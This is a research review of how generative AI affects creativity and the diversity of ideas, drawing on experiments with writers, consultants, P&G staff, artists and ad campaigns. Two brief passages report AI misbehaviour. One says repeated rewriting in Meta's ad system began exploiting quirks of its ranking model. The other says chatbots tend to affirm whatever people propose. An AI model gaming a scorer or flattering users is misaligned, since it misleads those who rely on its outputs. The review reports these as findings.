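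The paper's abstract says that both questions and suggestions raised quality while preserving diversity and ownership. The results don't support this for suggestions. Suggestions didn't raise quality in either experiment, and only the product experiment showed clearly more varied ideas with suggestions than with rewriting. Even questions did not fully preserve ownership, since people who answered them rated their ownership 0.4 points (about a third of a standard deviation) lower than people who worked alone.

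A hand-coded sample of 20 conversations per AI condition helps explain the results. About 90% of people in the rewriting condition accepted the AI's version without developing it further. Among those who received suggestions, 25% added nothing and 55% made only minor additions, mostly details the AI had proposed. People who answered the AI's questions did much more of the work themselves. One person had proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the AI mentioned that the cameras could see in low light and infrared, the person turned the idea into a system for detecting threats and protecting people.

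Answering questions took more effort than rewriting (60 versus 41 points on the workload scale). But suggestions took nearly as much effort as questions and brought no measurable gain, so effort alone isn't enough to produce a gain. Maier and colleagues suspect that an open question leaves more room for the person's own answer than a finished suggestion, which leaves little to interpret. Anderson and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why cards with vague instructions led to more varied ideas than ChatGPT did.

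The experiments don't show that the questions themselves caused the improvement, because people in this condition also received facts and analogies and followed a fixed series of steps. The group without AI had no such steps. Comparing this condition with a printed list of good questions would show how much of the benefit depends on AI.

The ordinary chatbot result is perhaps the most relevant to everyday use. In both experiments, people who could ask GPT-4.1 for anything did no better than people without it. The chatbot users' ideas were varied, but Maier and colleagues think this was partly because some ideas strayed from the task.

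In the product experiment, the researchers also had the AI rewrite ideas in stages, with the person choosing among three versions at each stage. Quality rose by 0.39 standard deviations, and the ideas were not significantly more alike than those from the question condition. But people's sense of ownership was much lower than with questions, by 1.33 standard deviations. Choosing among the AI's versions seems to have kept the pool of ideas varied without making people feel the ideas were theirs.

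### Own metaphors with AI explanations

AI can also help people express an idea without changing the idea itself. In March 2026, Dong and Yakura tested this with 644 people for *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026). About half were native English speakers, and the others had 34 different first languages. Each person wrote four metaphors about bad experiences, such as the messiest room they had ever lived in, and briefly explained each one.

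One group worked without AI. Another received five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o and could adopt, adapt or ignore them. The third group wrote their own metaphors and only then received five possible explanations, a process the researchers call AI refinement. The table shows how similar each group's metaphors were to the group's average, so a higher number means less diversity.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
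|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplied metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI supplied only explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers'. When the AI supplied metaphors, both groups' metaphors became more alike, and the difference in variety between the groups was no longer significant. Neither happened when the AI supplied only explanations.

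The design nearly guaranteed that last result. People in the refinement group finished their metaphors before they saw any AI output, so it had little opportunity to make the metaphors more alike. When Dong and Yakura measured metaphors and explanations together, similarity rose by 0.046 with AI explanations and by 0.028 with AI metaphors, and the two increases were not significantly different. The finding is therefore that people can keep their ideas varied by developing them without AI, although the finished texts still became more alike.

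A separate group of 351 people rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing whether AI had helped. For native speakers, AI metaphors raised ratings of novelty and surprise by 4.8 points and ratings of fit and explanation by 3.1. In the refinement group, where people wrote the metaphors and AI supplied the explanations, the gains were 2.9 and 3.2 points, so native speakers kept most of the benefit. The rise in novelty is odd, since AI didn't write these metaphors. Raters may have found a metaphor more original when a good explanation followed it, which would be another case of people mistaking polish for originality.

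Non-native speakers faced a harder choice between individual gains and group variety. AI metaphors raised their ratings for fit and explanation by 3.7 points but did not significantly improve novelty. AI explanations alone, which preserved the group's variety, brought them no significant gain on either measure.

Working in their first language may have helped non-native English speakers write more varied metaphors. Those in the AI groups could use the chatbot in their first language and have the result translated into English, and 84 of 228 did so. Their metaphors were slightly more varied than those of non-native speakers who used English, with similarity scores of 0.421 and 0.427. But participants chose the language themselves, and people who prefer to work in their first language may have more unusual ideas anyway.

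Dong and Yakura also tested whether AI could replace the variety that people bring. They gave three language models a description of each participant's background and had them write metaphors as that person. Every simulated group's metaphors were less varied than those of every human group, including the people who had received AI metaphors. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75% of the diversity of people without AI. Tools that use simulated people to widen a search for ideas, such as Choi and colleagues' system, may therefore add some variety but are a poor replacement for asking real people.

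### One person in a chain of AI writers

Newer systems can plan, write, check and revise a text with little human involvement. If a person does only one of these jobs, it matters which one. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six steps: plan, write, review, revise, review again and revise again. At each step, either a person or GPT-4 Turbo worked from the previous step's output. The study produced 427 versions of short stories, and 227 people rated their creativity from 1 to 7.

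All-AI chains produced stories that were rated more creative on average than those from all-human chains (5.10 compared with 4.35), but the AI stories were far less varied, with a diversity of 0.19 compared with 0.53. For example, two AI chains that started from the same prompt both wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. The human stories had an unusual disadvantage because six strangers worked on each one in turn.

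The researchers then had people do one job in an otherwise automated chain. In the reviewing and revising conditions, that job came up twice, and people did it both times.

| The person's job | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.358 |
| Writing the draft | 0.278 |
| Reviewing | 0.214 |
| Revising | 0.401 |

Reviewing added almost no variety because the AI's revisions mostly didn't follow the reviewers' advice. The sounding board in Chen and Chan's experiment reversed these roles, with the AI commenting and the person deciding what to change. Making the changes seems to give more influence than suggesting them.

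People added about as much variety to the first version of the story by planning it as by writing the draft. Later AI revisions reduced that variety by 0.04 when a person had planned the story and by 0.076 when a person had drafted it. In chains made up only of people or only of AI, Li and colleagues found that AI mostly rephrased the text and added detail, while people more often cut or changed parts of the plot. A person's plan may have survived better than a person's prose because the AI kept the story's events and rewrote its sentences.

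People who revised last preserved the most variety because no AI came after them. Their stories also had the lowest average creativity, 4.54, compared with 5.33 when people only reviewed. The best job for the person therefore depends on how much variety is worth. Li and colleagues put creativity and diversity on a common scale and combined them:

Value = *u* × diversity + (1 − *u*) × creativity

Here *u* is the weight given to diversity, from 0 to 1. It was best to have humans review when *u* was below about 0.2, plan when it was between 0.2 and 0.5, and revise when it was above 0.5. A company that needs one good story and a magazine that needs fifty different ones should therefore divide the work differently.

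These boundaries are approximate. Each condition had only about 22 to 24 complete chains, and none of the differences in creativity between the four jobs was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Their conclusion that planning keeps the creativity of AI writing means only that they found no significant loss. They also recruited people for each condition in a separate study instead of assigning them at random. Differences between the participants could explain a small difference in creativity, but are unlikely to explain the large differences in diversity. No other study has tested the same set of jobs.

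### Thinking first

If people's own plans and metaphors protect variety, an easy rule would be to think before opening the chatbot. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 people to use GPT-4 either from the start or only after writing at least three ideas of their own. Participants had to find arguments for a health claim, such as that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting and can make it worse.

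People who thought before using AI produced arguments less like the AI's. Similarity, measured by shared words, averaged 0.65 for them and 0.90 for people who had AI from the start. They also reported more confidence in their own creativity and more ownership. They produced more arguments on average (5.6 compared with 3.9), but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.063). The variety of each person's own arguments did not differ significantly between the groups.

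The experiment's rules explain part of the difference in similarity. People in the later group had to write three arguments before seeing any from the AI, and they could keep those arguments in their final list. The experiment had no group without AI and no ratings of quality, so it shows that waiting keeps people's work further from the AI's ideas but not that waiting improves the work.

Other experiments suggest that thinking of an idea before using AI isn't enough to keep work varied. In Maier and colleagues' study, everyone in the specially designed conditions began with their own idea, and rewriting still made the results more alike. About two-thirds of Anderson and colleagues' participants wrote down ideas before they asked ChatGPT, and their ideas still converged. An early idea helps only if the person keeps it when the AI offers a more polished one.

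### People choose the problem

Letting people decide what needs solving is another way to keep them in charge of the direction. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) studied ideas for products that college students could buy for less than $50. They define an idea as a match between a need and a solution. In one student's idea, the need was to wear high heels on formal occasions but still walk comfortably, and the solution was a shoe whose heel folds away or comes off.

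Ideas that came entirely from GPT-4 were less diverse than people's. Of the several remedies tested, having people identify needs and AI propose solutions was particularly successful at increasing diversity.

This fits the finding that homogenization is strongest when everyone works on the same defined problem. A model that always gave the same ten solutions to a given problem could still give 30 people up to 300 different ideas if each person brought a different problem. The method depends on people noticing different needs, and it can't help when a client or teacher has already set the problem.

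Some of the other remedies need no human ideas. Diversity also rose when the researchers gave the AI randomly chosen personas or design constraints, asked it to reason step by step, or pooled ideas from different companies' models. The gain from pooling shows that the models' most common ideas overlap only partly, even though Wenger and Kenett found different models' ideas much more alike than people's. Increasing the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000 also helped. The larger set covered nearly as wide a range as people's ideas, though AI rarely reached some areas that people had explored.

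Someone still has to read the 1,000 ideas. Kalman and Wan argue that when ideas become easy to generate, choosing and combining them becomes the bottleneck, and that people with too many options tend to accept the first plausible one. So even a large, varied list can lead to similar final choices.

Terwiesch and colleagues' study also suggests that using AI only for wording has limits. When AI rephrased people's product ideas in its own style, customers were about as willing to buy the products as before. For a product, the idea seems to matter more than its wording. AI explanations did help native speakers in the metaphor experiment, but there the explanation was part of what the raters judged.

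### Rewards for being different

Participants in most experiments have little reason to avoid the obvious answer. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether money changes this. In one trial, 200 people wrote 250- to 350-word short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote 100- to 125-word pitches for a digital camera. The researchers randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-5 mini and required them to use it at least once. They also told people, at random, that a bonus depended either on originality, with the largest payments for the most original work, or on meeting a standard of technical quality.

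In the camera trial, people with AI wrote more varied pitches when the bonus rewarded originality. The difference was significant on six of the seven embedding measures. In the short-story trial, most measures showed a difference in the same direction, but none of the differences was clear, possibly because the groups were half the size. The evidence that rewards reduce homogenization therefore comes mainly from one trial in which people wrote very short texts.

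Rewards didn't stop work written with AI from being more alike. Across both trials, it was significantly more alike than work written without AI in 19 of 28 comparisons. Everyone in the short-story trial had up to five minutes to plan without AI, so this is further evidence that thinking first isn't enough to prevent the similarity.

The researchers saved a copy of each text every five seconds to track how it changed. In the story trial, 91% of people asked for at least one complete draft, as did 83% in the camera trial. Many of the AI's stories began with the same words, such as "I woke up in". People then edited the drafts or asked for changes. Measured by the embeddings, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final texts. An experiment that stops at the AI's first answer would therefore overstate how similar people's finished work becomes.

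People who expected a reward for originality still used AI but kept less of its text. In the camera trial, the AI supplied a median of 67% of a pitch's three-word sequences with the originality bonus and 87% with the quality bonus. In the story trial, people with the originality bonus spent up to 50% more time writing prompts, but the variety of their stories did not increase in proportion. Most of the variety seems to have come from people's own editing.

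Stories that used less AI text than the median were about as varied as stories by people without AI. This comparison isn't randomized, because people chose how much AI text to keep, and those with a strong idea of their own may have kept less. People with more experience of AI kept more of its text and wrote more similar stories, so practice with the tools alone doesn't seem to keep stories varied.

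The language model GPT-6 Luna rated technical quality slightly lower when the bonus rewarded originality. To check whether the texts were varied only because they were worse, Jo and Raghavan compared texts with the same quality score. In the camera trial, the originality group's pitches were still more varied at every score from 5 to 8 out of 8. The quality score included organization and clear information, and an unconventional story can lose points on these without being worse.

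The originality group also competed for a limited number of payments, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus. The competition itself may have made people try harder to stand out. Real markets often combine competition with a reward for originality, as college admissions do, but Moon and colleagues found that application essays became more similar after ChatGPT's release, even though applicants have much more at stake than a bonus.

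### Showing people which ideas are common

People can't avoid a common idea if they don't know it is common. Khan and Wester built a writing tool that is meant to show them which ideas are common. When a user enters a request, the tool generates 12 answers in the background, displays them on a map, and marks in yellow where they cluster. Users can place their own draft on the map to see how close it is to the cluster. A slider controls how far the next AI answer should be from the cluster.

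To move away from common answers, the tool compares a larger language model with a smaller one. Both give each possible next word a score, and the tool subtracts part of the smaller model's score from the larger one's:

New score = larger model's score − λ × smaller model's score

The slider sets λ. In an invented example, the larger model gives *river* a score of 5 and *lantern* a 3, while the smaller model gives them a 4 and a 1. With λ at 0, only the larger model's scores count, and *river* ranks first. Setting λ to 1 subtracts the smaller model's scores, which leaves *river* with 1 and *lantern* with 2, so *lantern* ranks first. Words that both models score highly lose the most.

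Subtraction is more selective than raising the temperature, but it can also favor words that make no sense. The tool therefore excludes any word to which the larger model gives a very low probability, and it discourages repetition. When Khan and Wester removed these safeguards, the text became incoherent. The tool also lowers the scores of words in phrases that appeared in several of the 12 answers.

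In tests on 1,500 texts, the tool increased the variety of meaning by 85% to 167% and used 43% to 95% fewer common phrases, depending on the type of task. Sixteen regular AI users rated its output as more useful and more coherent than ordinary AI text. Eleven of them would use the strongest version for several tasks, compared with three for the ordinary version.

The user study is too small to establish how well the tool works, and it measured people's opinions of AI text, not the quality or variety of what they then wrote. The map also shows only what one small model tends to produce. Other models often favor similar ideas, so the map may still be a useful warning, but it can't show what other people will submit. If thousands of people used the tool on the same question, it would steer them all away from the same common idea, such as the river, and many might choose the same alternative,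 such as the lantern.

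## Professionals, firms and markets

Most of the experiments so far gave people a short task with little at stake. At work, people handle several tasks at once, know their field, and answer to managers and clients, so gains from the laboratory may not carry over. *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a Gallup survey in which only 26% of employees who used LLM tools said they had improved their creativity. Several studies have since measured the effect in firms, on an art platform and in advertising campaigns.

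### A week with ChatGPT at a consulting firm

In August 2023, Sun and colleagues ran an experiment with 250 non-managerial employees of a technology consulting firm in China, who worked in technology, sales and consulting, or administration. The researchers randomly gave half of them ChatGPT accounts, which ran through an interface the firm had built because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China. Employees with accounts received examples of how to use ChatGPT and were told not to share or discuss their accounts. They used it 34 times on average over about a week. Nobody in the other group reported using it.

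At the end of the week, the employees' 30 direct supervisors, who didn't know about the experiment, rated how creative each person had been. Two outside raters, who didn't know which employees had ChatGPT, scored each employee's written suggestions for protecting staff privacy on company devices.

| Rating (1 to 5) | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
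| Creativity, by supervisors | 3.05 | 4.14 | 1.25 |
| Novelty, by outside raters | 2.78 | 3.11 | 0.35 |
| Usefulness, by outside raters | 2.87 | 3.15 | 0.33 |

The gains in the outside ratings are close to the average gain of 0.27 that Holzner and colleagues found, mostly in laboratory and online experiments. After the researchers adjusted for employees' past performance, type of work and attitudes, the gain in usefulness was no longer significant and the gain in novelty was barely significant.

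The supervisors' ratings rose several times as much as the outside ratings. Supervisors saw a whole week of work, so they could notice benefits that one written answer wouldn't reveal. But they may also have given credit for faster work or better-written reports, which a questionnaire about general impressions can't separate from creativity. The outside ratings are therefore the safer estimate of how much the ideas improved.

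### Managing one's own thinking

Sun and colleagues expected ChatGPT to help most when people used metacognitive strategies, which means planning a task, checking whether their approach is working and changing it if it isn't. Someone who notices that they lack a particular fact can ask for it, when they might otherwise accept a general answer. Employees rated how often they used these strategies on a scale from 1 to 5.

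The researchers also asked about "cognitive job resources", which include useful information, freedom to choose a method, and chances to take a mental break or switch between hard and easy tasks. ChatGPT raised these resources by 1.01 points among employees who scored one standard deviation above average on metacognitive strategies. For those one standard deviation below average, the estimated rise was 0.26 points and not statistically significant. People who reported more resources also received higher creativity ratings.

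Sun and colleagues used these two links to estimate how much ChatGPT raised creativity through job resources. This path accounts for only about a sixth of the gain in the supervisors' ratings. The supplementary tables to *How and For Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* give the figures needed to calculate each group's total gain, which is the gain through job resources plus the gain from ChatGPT with resources held constant.

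| Gain from ChatGPT, in points | Through job resources: low strategies | Through job resources: high strategies | Whole gain: low strategies | Whole gain: high strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity, by supervisors | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Novelty, by outside raters | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.10 | 0.56 |
| Usefulness, by outside raters | 0.06 | 0.22 | −0.11 | 0.43 |

Supervisors saw about the same improvement in employees who often used metacognitive strategies to manage their thinking as in those who didn't. In the outside ratings, nearly all the benefit went to those who often used the strategies. Much of that difference comes from the employees without ChatGPT, among whom those who often used the strategies wrote less novel answers than the others. With ChatGPT, the two groups scored about the same for novelty, so the tool seems to have helped the strategy users catch up more than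 pull ahead.

The evidence on metacognition is also weaker than the evidence that ChatGPT helped. The researchers could randomize access to ChatGPT but not people's habits of thought, which they measured by self-report after the week ended. They did not preregister their analysis. A one-week study at one firm can't show what happens once the tool becomes routine.

### New products at Procter & Gamble

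*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), published in *Organization Science*, describes a larger experiment with more demanding work. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for new products, packaging, communication or retail displays. They worked on real problems from their own business units, such as oral care and grooming, and could expect the best proposals to be shown to the unit's leaders.

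The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one research and development specialist and one person from the commercial side, as is usual at the company at this stage. People given the tool also had an hour of training in prompting it. Experts in business and technology scored the solutions from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

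| Condition | Solutions | Quality gain over individuals without AI, in standard deviations | Share of solutions in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Pairs without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Individuals with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pairs with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

Individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than individuals without it, or about 10%. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, but this is weaker evidence of a benefit because chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.24).

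The researchers emphasize that pairs with AI were nearly three times as likely as individuals without AI to produce a top solution. But those groups differed in both the tool and the partner. When only the tool changed, the share rose from 9.5% to 15%, which was not statistically significant. The four conditions produced only about 9, 11, 12 and 19 top solutions, so a few different scores could have changed these comparisons.

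AI also changed the kind of solution people proposed. When people worked alone without AI, research and development specialists tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose market ideas. With AI, this difference disappeared. Pairs without AI tended to produce solutions that were clearly either technical or commercial, perhaps because one partner dominated, while pairs with AI produced more that fell in between. Technical and commercial solutions scored about equally well, so mixing the two didn't lower quality.

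This helps a company that wants each proposal to take account of both sides, but it is also a form of convergence, since people with different training ended up with similar types of idea. The researchers argue that AI did not homogenize the work, citing the unchanged gap between each person's or pair's best and worst ideas. But that gap measures differences in quality, not how similar the ideas were to other people's.

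Everyone first listed five ideas and then chose one to develop, which let the researchers see where AI helped. AI raised the average quality of the five initial ideas, so the benefit did not come only from better presentation of the final one. But people with AI were worse at choosing. They picked their best idea about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for random choice. The ideas they chose were still better overall, because they had better ones to choose from.

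The researchers suggest that chatbots tend to affirm whatever people propose, and that people may understand an idea less deeply when they didn't develop it alone. A large share of participants took more than three-quarters of their final sentences from the tool, while others took none.

Final solutions by individuals with AI averaged nearly 900 words, compared with about 380 without it. Among participants without AI, longer solutions did not score higher, which is some evidence that the experts weren't simply rewarding length. They may still have been impressed by how complete the AI-assisted solutions looked.

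Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard Business School institute involved, and one of the researchers had previously been a paid consultant for the company. The researchers registered their main questions in advance, which reduces how much such ties could shape the results. A more important limitation is that the outcome was an expert's score from a one-day workshop, which can't show whether the products would sell.

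### Artists who adopted image generators

Audience reactions provide evidence closer to market conditions. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Zhou and Lee studied more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of a large art-sharing platform. About 5,800 of these users were known to have adopted image generators such as Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, and the study compared what happened to their work after adoption with the work of artists who hadn't adopted one.

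*Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* (2024), from Boston University's Digital Business Institute, reports that the average adopter of generative AI published about 7 extra works in the month of adoption and 15 in the next. After this initial surge, the increase was about 25%. Viewers also marked works as favorites more often, on about 3% of views by the sixth month compared with about 2% before adoption, though there was no clear change in the first three months.

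Zhou and Lee used the distance between works to measure content novelty (what a picture shows) and visual novelty (its style). After adoption, average content novelty fell, while the novelty of the most unusual content rose slightly. Both average and peak visual novelty fell, which suggests that adopters were settling into a preferred style.

The opposite movements in content are less puzzling than they look, because an artist who makes more pictures has more chances to make an unusual one. Suppose novelty follows a bell curve and an artist makes ten pictures a month. The most novel will, on average, be 1.54 standard deviations above the artist's mean. The most novel of 20 pictures will be 1.87 above it. If AI doubles the artist's output but lowers average novelty by 0.2 standard deviations, the peak still rises:

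1.87 − 0.20 = 1.67, compared with 1.54 before

Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, tested this explanation on 31,076 creators over 27 months ending in December 2023. They represented the subject of each work as a point, drew the smallest convex shape that enclosed all the points in a group, and counted the works at its corners, which were the most unlike the rest. Creators with AI contributed about 2.2% more of these works than similar creators without it. After the researchers adjusted for how many works each group produced, the AI group contributed about 2.1% fewer. They found no sign that AI helped people discover new ideas except by letting them make more pictures.

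The extra novel works can still be valuable, since a viewer who finds one doesn't care how many ordinary pictures the artist also posted. But someone has to find the novel works among the ordinary ones. A valuable combination of familiar subjects may also lie well inside the shape, where it wouldn't count as novel.

### What adoption data can show

No one assigned these artists to use AI. Those who chose to do so may have differed from others in talent, ambition or free time. Zhou and Lee dealt with this by comparing changes instead of levels. In an invented example, adopters' favorites rise from 2.0% to 3.0% of views, while other artists' rise from 2.0% to 2.3%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

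(3.0 − 2.0) − (2.3 − 2.0) = 0.7 percentage points

This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between the groups, such as talent, and of changes that affect everyone, such as a busier platform. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Researchers can check whether the groups changed at the same rate before adoption, but they can't observe what adopters would have done afterward without AI.

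The obvious problem is that an artist with a burst of enthusiasm may try a new tool and also post more, experiment more and win more favorites, even if the tool has no effect. Zhou and Lee ran several tests for this. They also built artificial comparison groups that matched the adopters' earlier history, and the results were similar. These checks make a large error less likely, but Zhou and colleagues still describe their later study's findings as suggestive of a causal effect, not proof.

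Undisclosed use is less of a threat to the main conclusion. If some supposed non-adopters secretly used AI, the measured difference between the groups would probably understate the true effect. In the later study, the results held even if up to 30% of the comparison group were hidden users.

Favorites are also a limited measure of demand, because they are free to give and the people giving them may change when an artist starts posting in communities devoted to AI art. The data come from one platform, which Zhou and colleagues say serves mainly hobbyists, so the data don't show whether a professional illustrator who adopts AI will earn more.

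### How advertising agencies divide the work

Professionals who work for clients have to decide what to hand over to AI and what they can show. Clarke and Joffe (2025) interviewed 17 people, including copywriters, art directors and strategists, at 12 creative agencies in the United States and Canada in 2024. The agencies had from 50 to more than 75,000 employees.

Most of these professionals treated AI as a junior colleague whose work needed checking. One researcher used ChatGPT to sort customer comments line by line, and compared it to "a really underpaid year one management consulting analyst". A creative director had AI produce large amounts of copy, then picked out phrases to combine and rewrite himself. He also told it to answer first as the client's marketing executive and then as the consumer, because the two often wanted different things.

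In this arrangement, the professional sets the direction and revises last, the position that kept stories most varied in Li and colleagues' experiment. The arrangement also depends on the professional's existing knowledge. One art director, who asked for a building in the style of the architect Zaha Hadid, said that someone without her background might type "wavy building" and get a completely different result.

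Clients' attitudes limited how much AI work reached the public. Agencies used AI images widely in pitches and early concepts, where clients liked to see exactly what a designer had in mind. But one executive creative director said his agency had never shown consumers AI images in finished work, and some clients accepted AI for concepts but not for the final product. A copywriter said his agency didn't have to disclose AI use in a pitch but did once a campaign went ahead.

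In routine production, by contrast, one agency had copied the voices that shoppers hear in its clients' stores and used them to make new audio advertisements in two or three days instead of two or three weeks. Its creative director said the agency now did about half of the work this way. Another agency gave a client sample images and prompts so that the client could make new product pictures each month without a photo shoot.

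Clarke and Joffe's seventeen interviews show why a gain in an experiment may not appear in the work that reaches the market. If an agency uses AI only for pitches, better AI images may help it win clients without changing the advertisements that the public sees. The interviews can't show how common these practices are, and Clarke and Joffe did not measure whether the work improved.

### Clicks, opened emails and sales

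Advertising provides most of the direct evidence on demand, because companies can show different versions of an ad to randomly chosen people. Chen and Chan's experiment, which compared feedback with ghostwriting, measured clicks on social media. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes three much larger tests of a system at Meta.

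The system starts with human-written text. A language model writes five alternatives, and a second model ranks them. The researchers trained this ranking model on earlier experiments in which real audiences saw competing versions. Given this ranking, the language model writes five more alternatives, and the ranking model ranks all ten. People review the best candidates before the company sends them to customers.

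The ranking model gives each text a score, and the difference between two scores is a prediction of which text will win:

Probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

One round of rewriting raised the average score by about 0.3, which means the new version had a 57% chance of beating the earlier one. Further rounds did not raise the score, and they lowered the scores from a separate ranking model, because the rewriting had begun to exploit quirks of the first model.

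In the main test, 5.1 million people each received one of 50 versions of a promotional email. People had written 10 of the versions, and AI had refined the other 40. The best AI version led to 45.1% more opens than the best human version, and the six most successful versions were all AI-refined. The best AI version also beat the best human version by 46.7% in a test of phone notifications and by 36.2% in a second email campaign.

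These figures compare the best of many AI versions with the best of a few human ones. If AI and human versions had been equally good, the top six would still all have come from the AI group about 24% of the time, because it was four times as large. At most 22 of the 40 AI versions beat the average human version, so a typical AI version was roughly as good as a typical human one. The advantage came from producing many versions and finding the exceptional ones.

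Finding the versions that beat the best human one required testing on a real audience. The ranking model's top-ranked version finished 43rd out of 50, and the winner was only 19th in the model's ranking. None of the model's top ten beat the best human version, but its top 30 included five of the six that did. A company that used the model's first choice would have sent an email that performed worse than its own writers' average. Large advertisers can afford to test 30 versions on millions of people, but a freelance copywriter with a small client usually can't.

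Lee and colleagues reported email opens but not sales. Fang, Yuan and Zhang (2025) did measure sales in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, using randomized experiments with millions of users and products on an international retail platform. They found that generative AI increased sales, especially among less experienced shoppers, with no increase in returns or fall in customer ratings. This suggests that the gains didn't come from misleading people into buying things they disliked. But the platform itself deployed the AI, so these gains to a retailer don't show how much a designer or writer gains from using it.

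No comparable experiment in this report covers novelists, musicians or independent designers. Gains in one company's campaign may also overstate the benefit to a whole industry, because people have limited attention. If every sender uses AI to write more tempting emails, each may lose part of its advantage.

### Who gains

Several findings suggest that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger creators. Less creative writers gained most in Doshi and Hauser's short-story experiment, and pooled results show larger gains for laypeople. On the art platform, Zhou and Lee found that favorites were spread more evenly among AI adopters than among other artists. Adopters' most novel works also came from more people over time. The top tenth of contributors among eventual adopters produced nearly 35% of these works before image generators, but about 23% by late 2023. Among non-adopters, the top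 tenth still produced more than 30%.

The increase in novel work came mainly from artists who had explored few new subjects before, because AI raised their output most. The output of artists who were already exploratory changed little. This narrowed the gap between the two groups in the number of unusual works they produced, but the less exploratory artists did not necessarily get better at finding ideas.

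Sun and colleagues' result concerns a different trait, which may explain why it seems to point the other way. Someone can be a weak writer and still be good at noticing when a plan isn't working. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers could only press a button for a ready-made idea, so managing the tool well could hardly matter. The consulting firm's employees had to decide which tasks to use ChatGPT for, what to ask and when to try again. AI could therefore make skill at the task less important and skill at directing the work more important.

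The evidence for the second half of that explanation is limited to the outside ratings. Supervisors, who saw far more of each person's work, reported equal gains. The supervisors' ratings were much more uniform among employees with ChatGPT (a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 1.09). That looks like a narrowing of differences between employees, although an average above 4 on a five-point scale also leaves little room for differences at the top. The outside raters' scores varied about as much in both groups.

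The Procter & Gamble experiment provides less evidence than its researchers suggest that AI narrows the gap between less and more experienced workers. They emphasize that employees who rarely developed new products could use AI to match pairs that included someone with more experience. But among people working alone without AI, the less experienced employees scored only 0.02 standard deviations below the others, so there was almost no gap to close. When people working alone used AI, those who regularly developed products gained 0.43 standard deviations and the others gained 0.32.

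Talent may still matter for what people do with the tools. In PsyPost's *artificial intelligence and the emergence of generative synesthesia*, Zhou calls people's baseline creative talents key indicators of success with image generators. His data partly support this. Artists whose style had been most original before adoption gained the most favorites when they moved on to more novel subjects, but artists whose ideas had been less original could also gain if they explored new ones. These are correlations among people who chose both the tool and their subjects.

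Employers need to know whether people can learn to use AI well. Sun and colleagues note that metacognitive strategies can be taught, citing a two-and-a-half-hour training session that improved them. Their experiment didn't include such training. To test its value, researchers would need to measure employees' creative skill and working habits, then randomly assign them to receive the training, ChatGPT, both or neither.

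## Compared with AI alone and with a human partner

Most experiments on AI assistance compare people who use a tool with people who work alone. That is a weak test, because someone who is stuck can usually ask a colleague, and a client who only wants a good text can use what the AI writes by itself. In the pooled results across all kinds of tasks, people with AI do worse on average than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better.

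Working with a human partner takes up a second person's time, while having an AI work alone frees the user for other tasks. A tool can therefore be the sensible choice even when working with a human partner would produce better results.

### Two people, or one person and GPT-4o

In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, Lai, Luchini and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human partners. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned people to work with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 pairs). Every pair did the Alternate Uses Task and wrote short stories. Partners took turns, so each contributed about equally.

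In an interview, McAuliffe's *Q&A* (2026), two of the researchers report that pairs with AI produced about 12 uses per object and pairs of people about 10. The AI's ideas were also longer, at about 13 words compared with three for people's. If each partner supplied half of the ideas and people always wrote three words, a pair with AI wrote about 96 words per object (6 × 13 + 6 × 3) and a human pair about 30. The AI pairs' ideas also seemed more original at first, but not after the researchers accounted for length.

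Human pairs produced more varied ideas than people working with GPT-4o. The semantic distance between ideas grew in both conditions as the work went on, but it grew more for human pairs. People's own ideas were also less varied when their partner was GPT-4o, so the similarity of the AI's ideas doesn't fully explain the difference. The evidence that human pairs explored more widely is stronger than the evidence that each of their ideas was more original.

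Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged with an AI partner. Her co-author Roger Beaty adds that people draw on their own unusual experiences, while a language model tends toward predictable answers. Both explanations are interpretations of the result rather than findings.

Human pairs compare less favorably if people's time is scarce. Two people working together produced 10 uses, or five each, while one person with GPT-4o produced 12. Two people working separately, each with a chatbot, could produce about 24 uses, though with more overlap. It is unclear whether those 24 would span a wider range of ideas than the human pair's 10.

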